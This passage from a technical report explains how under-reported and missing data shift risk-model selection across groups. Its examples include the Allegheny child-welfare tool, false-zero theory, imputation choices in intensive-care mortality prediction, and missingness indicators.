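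ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* audited a slightly later version by comparing people whose inputs were identical except for the flag showing that the alleged perpetrator had a behavioural-health record. Those with the flag scored 0 to 3 points higher. A score of 18 or more for a household with a child under 16 triggers an investigation unless a supervisor overrides it, so three points can affect whether a household is investigated. Retraining the model without behavioural-health data changed its AUC by less than 0.01.

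In the tool's defence, Vaithianathan and colleagues linked its scores to records from the hospital that most of the county's children use, whatever their insurance. Children with a high-risk referral had 1.73 times the odds of a later hospital visit for an injury (1.41 for Black children and 1.89 for others). Allegheny County's web page about the model, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, also cites an independent ethical review that found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches.

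The hospital figures are evidence that the score tracks real harm, but they don't resolve Eubanks's objection. A score can track harm on average and still be too low for families whose treatment is missing from the file. Measuring that error would require private records that the county lacks.

### How false zeros flatten the slope

Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, studied the problem with a model simple enough to solve. Each person has true features $Z$, and the outcome is an exact linear function of them. The file contains

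$$X_j = Z_j\,\xi_j,$$

where $\xi_j$ is 1 if the agency recorded the value and 0 if it did not. The probability that $\xi_j$ is 1 depends on the person's group. The risk model receives neither the group nor $\xi_j$.

With one feature, $Y = \alpha + \beta Z$. Let $Z$ have mean $m$ and variance $v$ in both groups, and let $r$ be the reporting rate, the overall share of values that reach the file. Least squares on the recorded feature gives the slope

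$$\hat\beta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)} = \beta\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\xi Z, Z)}{\mathrm{Var}(\xi Z)}.$$

Because $\xi$ is independent of $Z$ and $\xi^2 = \xi$, the numerator of the fraction is $r(v+m^2) - rm^2 = rv$. The denominator is $r(v+m^2) - r^2m^2 = r\,(v + (1-r)m^2)$. The factor $r$ cancels:

$$\hat\beta = \beta\,\frac{v}{v + (1-r)\,m^2}.$$

If $m = 2$, $v = 1$ and $r = 0.5$, the fitted slope is one third of the true one. The false zeros sit two standard deviations below the true mean, but the people recorded as zero have average outcomes, which flattens the fitted line. If the feature has mean 0, the false zeros sit at the mean and the slope doesn't shrink.

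In this one-feature model, the harm comes when the model scores people, because everyone with a false zero gets the same low score. Suppose the file contains 80% of group A's values and 20% of group B's. Any cut-off above the score for a 0 then selects group A four times as often as group B, although the groups are identical. Shrinkage alone does not change who ranks highest, since any positive slope puts people in the same order.

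### Correlated features take over the weight

Real models have other features that partly stand in for the under-reported one. Let $S^2$ be the share of the variance of $Z_1$ that the other features explain, and assume that those features are uncorrelated with each other. Akpinar and colleagues' proof gives the weight on the under-reported feature as

$$\hat\beta_1 = \beta_1\,\frac{v(1-S^2)}{r\,v(1-S^2) + (1-r)(v+m^2)}.$$

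When $S^2 = 0$, this is the one-feature result. When features are correlated, the weight shrinks even if the mean is 0. Suppose again that two standardised inputs have a correlation of 0.8 and the outcome is their sum, but half the values of the first input are missing and recorded as 0. The weight on the first input falls from 1 to 0.53, and the weight on the second rises from 1 to 1.59. If the first input had a mean of 2, the weights would be 0.13 and 1.75.

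The weight on a complete feature rises if its correlation with the under-reported feature has the same sign as $\beta_1$, and falls otherwise. Akpinar and colleagues give the example of a health-risk score that counts visits to paediatricians and to internists. Both counts indicate poor health, but they are negatively correlated because children see paediatricians and adults see internists. Under-reporting one count would therefore reduce the weight on the other.

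### Selected too rarely or too often

To measure the effect on groups, Akpinar and colleagues fix the share of the whole population that the model selects, such as the 10% with the highest predicted risk. A group's excess selection rate is the share of its members selected by a model trained on the recorded features, minus the share selected by a model trained on the true ones. A positive value means under-reporting causes the group to be over-selected. Because the total is fixed, over-selecting one group means under-selecting the other.

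For normally distributed features with the same distribution in both groups, whether the group with more false zeros is under-selected or over-selected depends on how widely the scores spread. A high cut-off selects from the upper tail. If scores vary less when the first feature is 0, fewer people with a false zero reach that tail, and the group is under-selected. If scores vary more, the group is over-selected.

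In the two-input example, the gap between groups can run in either direction. Suppose again that the file has 80% of group A's values and 20% of group B's, and that the groups are the same size. The model selects 10% of people overall, and with complete records it would select 10% of each group.

| Correlation between inputs | Selected, A | Selected, B | Excess for B, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
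| 0.8 | 11.7% | 8.3% | −1.7 |
| −0.8 | 8.3% | 11.7% | +1.7 |

When the correlation is negative, a high value of one input usually comes with a low value of the other, which pulls the score back towards the average. A false zero removes this offsetting effect. The negative correlation has to be strong to produce over-selection, and a correlation of −0.5 would still leave group B under-selected. When all the true weights and correlations are positive, the group with more under-reporting is always under-selected at high cut-offs.

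### Adding zeros to public datasets

Akpinar and colleagues then put false zeros into real data. They used 195,665 California records from the American Community Survey (ACS), with income as the outcome, and 7,214 records of criminal defendants from the COMPAS dataset, with reoffending as the outcome. They replaced the real outcomes with the fitted values of a linear model, so that a linear model with complete data would make no errors. In one group at a time, they set between 10% and 90% of one numeric feature's values to 0 and retrained the model.

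When education or weekly working hours were under-reported for a group in the ACS data, the model under-selected that group, whether it was women, men or a racial group. More false zeros generally produced a larger effect. The theory predicts this result because all the numeric features in the dataset are positively correlated. Selection here means a high predicted income, which is not a burden, but the arithmetic is the same as for risk.

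In the COMPAS data, the number of prior offences mattered most. When Akpinar and colleagues deleted prior offences from the records of defendants who were not African American, the model selected too few of them as high-risk. They compare the deleted offences to offences that never lead to an arrest. If the police catch one group more often for the same conduct, that group's fuller records raise its predicted risk. The effect stayed about the same size when they added random noise to the outcomes.

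False zeros in some other features had different effects. In a third dataset, of 1,000 German credit applicants, they made little difference. In COMPAS, setting ages to 0 led to over-selection because younger defendants have a higher predicted risk. This case is artificial, since anyone checking the file would notice defendants aged 0.

### The county birth records

The most realistic experiment used birth records of 39,365 children from an unnamed US county. The data included 51 features and the real outcome, which was whether the child entered foster care within three years. Medicaid covered 28% of the families. Akpinar and colleagues modelled the task on Hello Baby, an Allegheny County programme that offers voluntary support to families with newborns.

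Researchers fitted one logistic regression to the data as recorded and another after setting all behavioural-health features to 0 for mothers not on Medicaid. At overall selection rates below 10%, the second model selected Medicaid families about 10% more often than the first, a relative increase equivalent to a rise from 20 to 22 families in every 100. Neither model received insurance status or race as an input. Black families were also selected somewhat more often, since Black mothers in the county were more likely to be on Medicaid.

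The comparison probably understates the effect of under-reporting, because the recorded data must already lack much of the private treatment. It also measures selection rather than error, so it doesn't show how many of the additional Medicaid families were false positives. Families selected by Hello Baby are offered help, so over-selection may benefit them, but the same shift would burden families if the model triggered investigations.

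### Why the usual remedies fail

The ACLU's audit found that dropping the under-reported feature barely reduced the Allegheny tool's accuracy, but a small change in AUC can come with a large change in who is selected. In the birth records, removing the behavioural-health features reversed the disparity between Medicaid and other families and clearly increased the selection of Black families when the overall rate was below about 7%. In the ACS data, women worked 35.4 hours a week on average and men 40.1. Without hours worked as a feature, the model could not account for this difference, and it over-selected women and under-selected men.

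Another option is to train only on records with a nonzero value. If the outcome is linear and the feature is not binary, this recovers the true weights. It did so in COMPAS, but the disparity grew and accuracy fell. The true weights are the best ones for complete records, but the model still has to score people with false zeros. A model trained on the flawed data relies more on correlated features than a model with the true weights does. In the two-input example with a correlation of 0.8, using the true weights would change the selection rates from 11.7% and 8.3% to 14.0% and 6.0%.

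When missing values are recorded as 0, multiple imputation has to treat every 0 as missing. In the COMPAS data, this assigned offences to many defendants who had none. The group with under-reported offences went from under-selected to over-selected, and the model's weights had large errors even when few values were missing. When many values were missing, the results resembled those from dropping the feature, because the imputed values added no information beyond the other features.

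### The augmented loss and the best fill value

Akpinar and colleagues' own remedy separates training from prediction. For training, they replace the usual loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction) with an augmented loss. If $\ell(x_1)$ is the loss on a record whose first feature is $x_1$, with everything else unchanged, the augmented loss is

$$\tilde\ell = \frac{1}{r}\,\ell(X_1) - \frac{1-r}{r}\,\ell(0).$$

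With $r = 0.5$, a record with a reported value $z$ contributes $2\ell(z) - \ell(0)$, and a record with a false zero contributes $2\ell(0) - \ell(0) = \ell(0)$. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is $\ell(z)$, the loss on the true value. For a true zero, both expressions equal $\ell(0)$. The correction does not require knowing which zeros are false.

For prediction, the method replaces every 0 with one constant. If the model has the true weights, the constant that minimises squared error is the mean true value among people with a recorded 0, $E[Z_1 \mid X_1 = 0]$. This simplifies to

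$$\frac{(1-r)\,E[X_1]}{r\,P(X_1 = 0)}.$$

Suppose that 50 of 100 defendants have no prior offences, the other 50 average four each, and half of the values in each group are missing and recorded as zero. The file then has 75 zeros, 25 of which are false and hide 100 offences. The best single value to replace all the zeros is their true average, 100/75, or 1.33. An imputation model trained on the nonzero records would fill in about 4 if the other features were uninformative.

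In the COMPAS experiment, Akpinar and colleagues used separate reporting rates and fill values for each group. The disparity shrank considerably, with no loss of accuracy compared with training directly on the flawed data.

The method requires $r$, which the file does not contain. An outside source, such as a private insurer's claims, could help estimate it. Without one, Akpinar and colleagues train a classifier to predict from the other features and the outcome whether the recorded value is nonzero, then average its predictions over held-out records that do have a nonzero value. This estimate is correct only if the other features and the outcome make it certain that these people's true values are nonzero. Otherwise, it is too low. For complete COMPAS data, where the true rate is 1, the estimate was 0.811. In the example of the 100 defendants, that error would assign 0.93 offences to each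 person who truly had none, even if every record were correct.

When the reporting rate is low, chance variation in a small group could have a large effect on the fitted model. At $r = 0.1$, for example, the augmented loss multiplies the recorded loss by 10 and subtracts 9 times the loss at zero. Squared-error training also needs an added constraint to keep the augmented loss from falling below zero. The group-specific version requires each person's group label at the time of prediction, even though the risk model does not use the label.

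The best fill minimises prediction error, which does not necessarily equalise selection. In the two-input example, the best fill is 0 because the first feature has a mean of 0, so the full method would produce the same 14.0% and 6.0% as the true weights alone. This gap is wider than with no correction. A fill that varied with the second input would do better.

The theory also assumes that one feature is under-reported, and at random within each group. But missing health data tend to come in clusters. For example, a record usually contains both diabetes and insulin or neither, as Emily Getzen and Qi Long explain in an interview with Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. In their 2023 study, they simulated such linked gaps and found that methods that ignore the links underestimate the harm to prediction for underserved patients. Akpinar and colleagues tested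 their correction only on artificial outcomes and left its use on real administrative data to future work.

### Under-recording among people with poor access to care

Later research has looked at related problems but has not tested this correction directly. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) proposes a neural network that corrects for unreported crime while controlling for fairness across groups.

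The closest evidence from medicine is *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024), which compared the conditions that 134,513 participants in All of Us, a US research programme, reported having with those in their health records. For 29 of 37 conditions, the records of people who had delayed care or struggled to afford it were significantly more likely to lack a condition they had reported. Among people who reported high blood pressure, for example, the record lacked it for 47% of those with poor access to care and 41% of the rest.

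Here the disadvantaged group is the one with missing data, the reverse of the Medicaid case. A model that predicted new cases of type 2 diabetes from the records had a sensitivity of 57.0% for people who had delayed care and 58.2% for those with cost problems, compared with 66.4% for people with neither. As in Akpinar and colleagues' main result, the model under-selects the group with more missing information. But in this case under-selection harms that group, because being flagged for diabetes can lead to earlier treatment.

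Adding an indicator for standard access to care made little difference to the model. Adding patients' self-reported conditions raised sensitivity in the cost-constrained group from 58.2% to 69.4% and largely closed the gap. But the sample of 52,046 people had only about 310 new diabetes cases, so these percentages are probably less certain than the published intervals of under one point either way imply. Zink and colleagues also treated patients' own reports as correct and took the diabetes diagnoses from the same incomplete records. Someone with undiagnosed diabetes counts as healthy in both training and testing, so the true sensitivity for people with poor access could be even lower.

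## Mean, group-mean and multiple imputation

When a file marks which values are missing, an analyst can estimate them from the recorded ones. The simplest method uses an average, and a more elaborate one, which medical statisticians often recommend, uses a chain of regression models. With either method, the analyst can treat the population as a whole or take each person's group into account. That choice can change which group's patients a model misses, even if overall accuracy stays the same.

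### Population means and group means

Population-mean imputation replaces every missing value of an input, both in training and in later use, with the average of all its recorded values in the training data. If 10,000 patients in group A have recorded laboratory values averaging 8.9, and 1,000 patients in group B have values averaging 10, the population mean is 9. Each group affects the mean in proportion to its number of recorded values, so a group with many missing values has less influence than its size would suggest. Median imputation uses the middle recorded value instead, which a few extreme results barely affect.

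Group-mean imputation fills group A's missing values with 8.9 and group B's with 10. It requires a group label for every new patient as well as for everyone in the training data.

If values are missing completely at random (MCAR), the population mean is right on average across everyone but 1 too low for group B. The group mean is right on average for group B if missingness within that group is unrelated to the value itself.

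Mean and group-mean imputation both give the same number to people whose true values differ. If 40% of a group's values are missing, filling them with the group mean leaves that group's column with only 60% of the variance of its recorded values. Filling also weakens the column's relationship to the other inputs, so a model shifts weight to correlated inputs, as it does with false zeros.

### Chained equations

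Regression imputation uses the other values in each record to distinguish these people. Multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE) extends it to data with gaps in many variables and adds random variation to reflect uncertainty about each missing value. The following steps apply MICE to intensive-care records with gaps in lactate and several other tests.

1. Write a placeholder into every gap. *Comparing optimal transport and machine learning approaches for databases merging* describes using the mean or the most common category, while the tutorial *Missing Data in Clinical Research* uses random draws from the recorded values.
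2. Remove the placeholders for one variable, such as lactate.
3. Fit a regression that predicts lactate from all the other variables, using only patients with a recorded lactate value.
4. Draw a set of regression coefficients at random from the range that the data support, then use them to draw a value for each missing lactate result. *A Multiple Imputation Approach to Distinguish Curative From Life‐Prolonging Effects* draws the coefficients from a normal distribution centred on the fitted ones.
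5. Do the same for the next incomplete variable, treating the new lactate values as real, and continue until every incomplete variable has had a turn.

These turns make up one cycle. Standard software runs 5 to 20 cycles and keeps the final values as one completed dataset, according to *Missing Data in Clinical Research*. It repeats this process to produce $M$ datasets that differ only in their imputed values.

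Researchers who want to estimate a quantity, such as the effect of a treatment, analyse each dataset separately and combine the results by Rubin's rules. The combined estimate is the average of the $M$ estimates, and its variance is

$$T = W + \left(1 + \frac{1}{M}\right)B,$$

where $W$ is the average variance within a dataset and $B$ is the variance of the estimates between datasets. If the missing values could plausibly be very different, $B$ is large and the confidence interval widens. A single fill has no $B$, so it makes the result look more certain than it is.

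Jeanselme and colleagues created ten completed datasets, trained a model on each and averaged the ten predictions for every new patient. Averaging the predictions, rather than the imputed values, reduces the distortion described earlier, which occurs when a logistic model receives an average in place of a missing value.

MICE assumes that values are missing at random (MAR) given the variables in the regressions, and that the regressions have the right form. Analysts therefore often add variables that might explain why values are missing. Jeanselme and colleagues tested this practice by adding group membership to the regressions, a version they call Group MICE.

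### When a group's own mean is the worse fill

A group mean seems bound to be closer to the truth for that group than a population mean, but it can be further away. Jeanselme and colleagues analysed this through reconstruction error, the average squared distance between imputed values and the true values they replace. If $c$ is the fill value, and the missing values of a group have a true mean of $\mu_{mis}$ and a variance of $\sigma^2_{mis}$, the group's reconstruction error is

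$$(c - \mu_{mis})^2 + \sigma^2_{mis}.$$

The first term is the squared bias. The second measures how much the values vary, so it is the same for every constant. We can therefore compare two constants by their squared biases alone.

For a group mean, the bias is the difference between the mean of the group's recorded values, $\mu_{obs}$, and $\mu_{mis}$. It depends on the observation rate $p$, which is the share of the group's values that someone recorded, and on the correlation $\rho$ between a person's value and whether it was recorded. The covariance between these two is $p(1-p)(\mu_{obs} - \mu_{mis})$. By the definition of correlation it is also $\rho\,\sigma\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the value across the whole group. Setting the two expressions equal gives

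$$\mu_{obs} - \mu_{mis} = \frac{\rho\,\sigma}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

If the correlation $\rho$ between a value and whether it is observed is 0, filling with the group mean has no bias at any observation rate $p$. With a correlation of 0.2, a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 5 and an observation rate of 50%, the fill is 2 too high on average. At an observation rate of 90%, the bias rises to 3.3, because when few values are missing, they must differ more from the observed ones to produce the same correlation. However, fewer people are affected. Averaged over everyone in the group, including people with observed values, the squared bias is $\rho^2\sigma^2/p$, which is 2 at an observation rate of 50%, 1.1 at 90% and 10 at 10%.

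Filling with the population mean adds another source of bias, the difference between the group's recorded mean and the population's. This difference can offset the bias from filling with the group mean. In the laboratory example, group B's recorded mean is 10 and the population's is 9. If group B's missing values have a true mean of 8, the group mean is 2 too high and the population mean is 1 too high. The table gives the squared bias of each fill for this and other possible true means.

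| True mean of group B's missing values | Squared bias, group mean (10) | Squared bias, population mean (9) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 9.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 |

The group mean is the better fill whenever the true mean is above 9.5, the midpoint between the two constants. Limited access to care, one of the three routes to unequal gaps, fits the row for 10 if patients without the test are otherwise like those with it. The row for 8 could arise if clinicians skip the test in patients who look well and high values indicate illness.

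The recorded data are identical in every row, so an analyst cannot use them to tell which row is correct. Outcomes give indirect evidence. If untested patients die less often than tested ones, their values may be lower, but they may also differ in other ways that affect survival. Testing a random sample of the patients who would normally go untested would give direct evidence.

A small group's mean is also hard to estimate accurately. Suppose that group B has only ten recorded values, with a standard deviation of 5, and that its missing values average 10, the most favourable case for the group mean. Chance error in the mean of ten values adds 25/10, or 2.5, to the expected squared error. The population mean adds a squared bias of only 1 and almost no chance error, because it is estimated from thousands of values. Group B would need more than about 25 recorded values before its own mean became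 the better fill.

### What reconstruction error leaves out

A fill with a lower reconstruction error can still lead to more missed patients. If group B's missing values average 8 and high values indicate danger, filling with 9 is more accurate than filling with 10. But filling with 10 gives untested patients higher scores, so at a fixed cut-off the model flags more of them, missing fewer who need care but raising more false alarms. Squared distance is the same for overestimates and underestimates of equal size, but here overestimates tend to lower the false negative rate and underestimates tend to raise it. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) makes the related point that more accurate imputation is not necessarily fairer, especially in data with historical biases.

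Reconstruction error also penalises the random draws in multiple imputation. If two standardised, normally distributed inputs have a correlation of 0.8 and one has values missing completely at random, filling the gaps with the mean gives a reconstruction error of 1. Predicting the missing values from the other input reduces the error to 0.36. A random draw from the correct distribution has twice that error, 0.72, because the draw varies around the prediction just as the true value does. Averaging ten draws reduces the error to about 0.40. The single draw is the worst of these regression-based guesses for any one patient, but it is the only one that preserves the spread of the original values.

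### Three mechanisms in a simulation

To see how these errors affect predictions, Jeanselme and colleagues simulated patients with two inputs and a condition that showed itself differently in a majority and a minority group. They deleted values of the second input in three ways, corresponding to limited access, guidelines based on one group, and clinicians who record a value only when they expect it to be abnormal. They then filled in the missing values and used logistic regression to predict the condition. The 2022 experiment had 10,000 majority and 100 minority patients, and the 2023 version had 100,000 and 1,000. Both repeated each scenario 100 times.

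In the 2022 runs, all the imputation methods gave a similar overall AUC under limited access. In the minority group, however, AUC was 0.1 higher with Group MICE than with MICE. Under the guideline scenario, plain MICE worked better for the minority group. When clinicians recorded only abnormal values, Jeanselme and colleagues found no conclusive difference between the two methods.

They suggest that adding group membership can introduce noise. Another possible explanation is that a regression with group membership as one extra term shifts the minority's line up or down without changing its slope. Suppose the second input equals the first in the majority. In the minority, the first input averages 3, and the second equals 10 minus the first. The majority is so large that the fitted slope is close to 1.

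Under limited access, the second input is recorded for a random subset of minority patients, who average 3 on the first input and 7 on the second. Group MICE therefore learns to add 4 to the first value for minority patients. For a minority patient with a first value of 2 and a true second value of 8, MICE imputes about 2 and Group MICE about 6.

Suppose that a guideline reserves the test for patients with high first values. The minority patients who receive it average 6 on the first input and 4 on the second, so Group MICE subtracts 2 for that group. It imputes about 0 for the same untested patient, further from the true 8 than MICE's 2. The added variable explains part of why values are missing, as the standard advice intends, but the regression still has the wrong slope for the minority. Giving each group its own slope would fix this invented case, although a small group may have too few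 recorded values to estimate one well.

Only the minority had missing values in the limited-access and guideline scenarios, and only the majority had them in the third, where clinicians recorded abnormal values. The simulation therefore cannot separate the effect of the missingness mechanism from the effect of which group has missing values. In the 2022 version, each run tested the model on 20% of the patients, including about 20 from the minority, so the results depend on averaging over many runs.

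### Predicting death in intensive care

The experiment on real patients used the 36,296 adults in MIMIC III whose test orders were described in the first part of the report. A logistic regression used each patient's latest results on 67 laboratory tests from the first 24 hours to predict whether the patient would die within the next seven days. The researchers trained it on 80% of the patients, used 10% to choose how strongly to penalise large weights, and tested it on the remaining 10%.

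Jeanselme and colleagues report results for two versions of this pipeline that differed only in how they filled missing test values. One used the population mean, and the other used separate means for Black and non-Black patients. They count a patient as missed if the patient died but ranked outside the 30% with the highest predicted risk.

| Fill | Overall AUC | Missed, Black | Missed, non-Black | Black minus non-Black |
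|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population mean | 0.745 | 27.1% | 36.6% | −9.5 points |
| Group mean | 0.744 | 45.8% | 35.0% | +10.8 points |

An analyst comparing these fills on overall AUC would have no reason to prefer either. The model missed a smaller share of deaths among Black patients than among other patients when it used population means, but a larger share when it used group means. Nearly all of this change came from Black patients, whose false negative rate rose by 18.7 percentage points with the switch to group means, while the rate for everyone else fell by 1.6 points.

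An audit that reported only the size of the gap would also omit the reversal. Jeanselme and colleagues define the fairer of two pipelines as the one with the smaller absolute difference in performance between groups. By that definition, the two fills are nearly equally fair, with gaps of 9.5 and 10.8 points, although they have opposite consequences for Black patients.

Switching from the population mean to group means would mostly affect the smaller group, because the population mean is already close to the larger group's mean. Jeanselme and colleagues report averages for test orders and distinct tests by ethnicity and by survival, which imply that very roughly 8% of the patients were Black and about 7% died. If 8% of the recorded values also came from Black patients, the switch moved the fill for Black patients by 92% of the difference between the Black and non-Black means, and the fill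 for other patients by only 8% of it.

These small changes add up. Patients had results for about 41 of the 67 tests on average, so the pipeline filled in about 26 values per person. If the new fills lowered the log-odds of death by an average of 0.02 per missing test and the model's weights stayed the same, the log-odds would fall by 0.52 in total, cutting the predicted odds of death by about 40%. Retraining also changes the weights, so this calculation illustrates a mechanism and does not reconstruct the experiment.

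Even a large fall in the model's accuracy among Black patients would barely change overall AUC, because AUC is calculated from pairs of patients, one who died and one who survived. If death rates were similar in both groups, only about 0.6% of the pairs would consist of two Black patients, and about 15% would include at least one.

### How firm the reversal is

The small number of Black patients who died also limits what the experiment can establish. By the rough shares above, they made up about 20 of the roughly 3,630 patients in the test set, and the true number was probably no more than a few dozen. In a group of 20, a change of 18.7 points is about four people, and the standard error of a false negative rate near 37% is about 11 points, as large as either gap in the table.

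The comparison used the same patients for both fills, so the change in the model's decisions about them is real. The change might differ in size or direction for other Black patients.

The uncertainty estimates come from bootstrapping, which here means drawing 100 new test sets at random from the original one. This accounts for chance in who ended up in the test set, but the trained model and the fill values stay fixed, so the estimates understate how much the result might change with different training data.

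The 2022 version of the study compared median imputation, MICE and Group MICE on the same task. The overall AUCs were again close, at 0.748, 0.742 and 0.738, each with a bootstrap standard deviation of about 0.01, so the two MICE methods ranked patients no better than median imputation did. Compared with MICE, Group MICE halved the priority care that went to Black patients and doubled the false negative gap in favour of non-Black patients. The result for group means was in the same direction, but both results come from the same hospital's records, so this is not an independent replication.

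The group-specific version harmed some disadvantaged groups but not others. Jeanselme and colleagues found that Group MICE had the smallest false negative gap between women and men but the largest gaps by ethnicity and by insurance, so a hospital that chose it to narrow the gap between the sexes would have widened the other two. Group MICE missed more Black patients and fewer publicly insured ones. Under all the methods, women were more likely than men to receive priority care, yet the model missed a larger share of the women who died.

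Missingness indicators had a much larger effect on accuracy than the choice of fill. Adding them to Group MICE raised the overall AUC from 0.738 to 0.786, a gain of about four bootstrap standard deviations. In the simulation, though, indicators improved on Group MICE when clinicians recorded only abnormal values but hurt performance under limited access. There, only minority patients had missing values, so the indicator mainly identified who was in the minority and carried no further information about their health.

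All these comparisons used logistic regression, which cannot apply a separate rule to filled records. A more flexible model might depend less on the fill value, given enough data. None of them included zero-filling, and although the population-mean results also apply to zeros in standardised inputs, the experiments did not test zeros on the raw scale. Jeanselme and colleagues caution that other datasets may have different gaps, or none.

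### A later test with a different model

In *Real world deployment of a pancreatic cancer risk model*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a larger population with a more flexible model, a random survival forest, which combines many decision trees. They used it to predict pancreatic cancer within 18 months among members of a health plan in Southern California. They retrained it on 801,239 patients from 2018 and 2019 and tested it on 350,677 from 2020. Age and abdominal pain were always recorded, but HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar) and recent changes in weight and in a liver enzyme were often missing.

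Only 40,300 test patients, or 11%, had all five inputs. They accounted for 49 of the 253 cancers, so complete-case analysis would have left out four fifths of them. Cancer was also about 1.7 times as common among patients with complete records as in the whole test population, which is evidence against values being missing completely at random.

Chen and colleagues compared three ways of handling missing inputs. Sub-models used a separate forest for each of the eight possible combinations of missing inputs. Stacked multiple imputation added new patients to the original development data and imputed everyone together. Fixed chained equations applied previously fitted imputation models in a set order, so a hospital could use this method without the development data. The table shows how the retrained model performed when it flagged the 1% of patients with the highest predicted risk. The C-index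 is a version of AUC for outcomes that occur over time.

| Method | C-index | Cancers detected, of 253 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-models | 0.85 | 60 | 23.7% |
| Stacked multiple imputation | 0.79 | 34 | 13.4% |
| Fixed chained equations | 0.83 | 52 | 20.6% |

Predicted risks matched actual risks least well for Black patients. Stacked multiple imputation improved that match but detected the fewest cancers overall. The best method for Black patients therefore depends on whether the hospital needs accurate probabilities or a short list of people to screen.

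Whether the model had a higher sensitivity for Black or for White patients also depended on the method. This resembles the reversal in MIMIC III, except that here the three methods differed in overall accuracy. This result is based on even fewer people. The model detected only nine, five and six cancers among Black patients under the three methods, so one or two more detections could change the order.

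## Keeping a record of what was missing

Mean imputation and chained regressions both replace a missing value with an estimate. Even a good estimate enters the model in the same form as a measurement. The fact that nobody took the measurement may itself help predict the outcome, and an analyst who fills the gap without recording that the value was missing can lose that information.

### Two patients with the same record

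In an invented example, 400 intensive-care patients look alike except for their lactate tests. Of these, 300 had a normal result of 1, and the other 100 had no test. The hospital's system fills in a 1 for anyone without a result.

| | Lactate on file | Lactate after filling | Deaths among such patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 of 300 (4%) |
| Patient 2 | None | 1 | 16 of 100 (16%) |

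After filling, the model receives identical inputs for both patients, so its best prediction for each is a 7% risk of death (28 deaths in 400). If the hospital flags patients with a risk of 10% or more, it flags none of the 400 and misses all 28 deaths. A model with a record of which values were missing would flag the untested patients, 16 of whom died. If most untested patients belong to one group, that group also has most of these avoidable misses. A flexible model could recognise the filled values if no tested patient had the same number, but normal results are common.

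Feng, Calmon and Wang (2023) proved in *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* that imputing values without recording which were missing can greatly reduce accuracy. In their example, an input is missing for exactly those people who have the outcome, say 20% of the population, and is evenly split between 0 and 1 for everyone else. A classifier that predicts the outcome whenever the input is missing is always right. If the analyst fills the gaps with 1, the people recorded as 1 include 40% of the population without the outcome and 20% with it. The best classifier then predicts "no outcome" for everyone and is right 80% of the time. Filling with 0 gives the same result. In general, if a share $a$ below one third has the outcome, imputation lowers accuracy by $a$, and neither more data nor a better classifier can recover the loss.

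The theorem proves that such datasets exist, but not that they are common. It is also about the accuracy achievable under a fairness constraint, here equalised odds, rather than the size of the gap between groups. In the construction, filling in the missing values raises the false negative rate from 0 to 100% in both groups, so equalised odds holds before and after.

### Two possible predictions

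Whether a model should use the pattern of missing values depends on what it is meant to predict. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, give the example of a model that predicts severe brain injury from whether a patient takes blood thinners. Patients with a brain injury may be unable to say what they take. For a patient who gives no answer, the model could predict the average risk among all patients or the higher risk among patients who give no answer. In symbols, the choice is between

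$$P(Y \mid X_{obs}) \quad\text{and}\quad P(Y \mid X_{obs}, M).$$

Analysts can estimate $P(Y \mid X_{obs}, M)$ under any missingness mechanism, including MNAR, because every training record shows which of its values are missing. Estimating $P(Y \mid X_{obs})$, however, requires an assumption about the mechanism. For example, to find the risk for everyone who takes blood thinners, an analyst would need to know which of the patients with no recorded answer take them.

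Standard multiple imputation is meant to estimate $P(Y \mid X_{obs})$, the distribution of the outcome given only the observed inputs. Catoire and colleagues simulated five missingness mechanisms, with 701 pairs of training and test sets for each and up to 70% of one input missing. Two methods came very close to the best possible prediction under all five mechanisms: fitting a separate model for each pattern of missing inputs, and multiple imputation with missingness indicators. Multiple imputation without indicators came that close only under the two mechanisms where the pattern of missing inputs added no information about the outcome.

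Statisticians have long criticised missing-value indicators, partly because filling gaps with a constant and adding an indicator can bias a model's coefficients, even when data are missing completely at random (*Missing Data and Prediction*, 2017). This bias matters much less to a researcher who only needs accurate predictions than to one who wants to interpret the coefficients.

### Missingness indicators

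Let $m_j$ be the indicator for input $x_j$, with 1 for a missing value and 0 for a recorded one. After zero-filling, a linear model computes

$$s = b_0 + \sum_j w_j x_j(1-m_j) + \sum_j b_j m_j.$$

If missing lactate values are filled with zero, lactate has a weight of 0.5 and its indicator has a weight of 1, a missing test adds 1 to the score, the same as a lactate of 2 would. Training has in effect set the fill value to 2. In general, the implied fill is $b_j/w_j$, the indicator's weight divided by the feature's weight. If the analyst had used a constant other than zero, training would change the indicator's weight to compensate, apart from the effect of any penalty on large weights. Indicators therefore make a linear model's group error gaps depend much less on the choice of constant.

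An indicator cannot change the weight on another input. In the earlier example of two correlated inputs, the weight on $x_1$ should have risen from 1 to 1.8 when $x_2$ was missing. Feng and colleagues make this change possible by adding products of the form $m_k(1-m_j)x_j$, a method they call affinely adaptive classification. In that example, the product of $x_1$ and the indicator for $x_2$ would get a weight of 0.8, which raises the total weight on $x_1$ to 1.8 only when $x_2$ is missing. The number of columns grows quickly, and 20 incomplete inputs produce 380 products.

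### Separate models for separate patterns

Pattern sub-models need no imputation, because each new person gets a score from the model for their own pattern of missing values. *Missing Data and Prediction* describes this approach as the limit of multiple imputation with missingness indicators.

The main difficulty with fitting a separate model for each pattern of missing data is that some patterns are rare, especially in small groups. One solution is to fit each model to every record that has at least the required inputs. This gives each model more data, but the model no longer describes only the people with that pattern. In Catoire and colleagues' simulation, the predictions from this approach differed from both targets under two of the three missing-not-at-random (MNAR) mechanisms.

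Feng and colleagues instead merge patterns into clusters:

1. Start with all patterns in one cluster.
2. For each input, divide the cluster into records with and without that input, and fit a linear classifier to each part.
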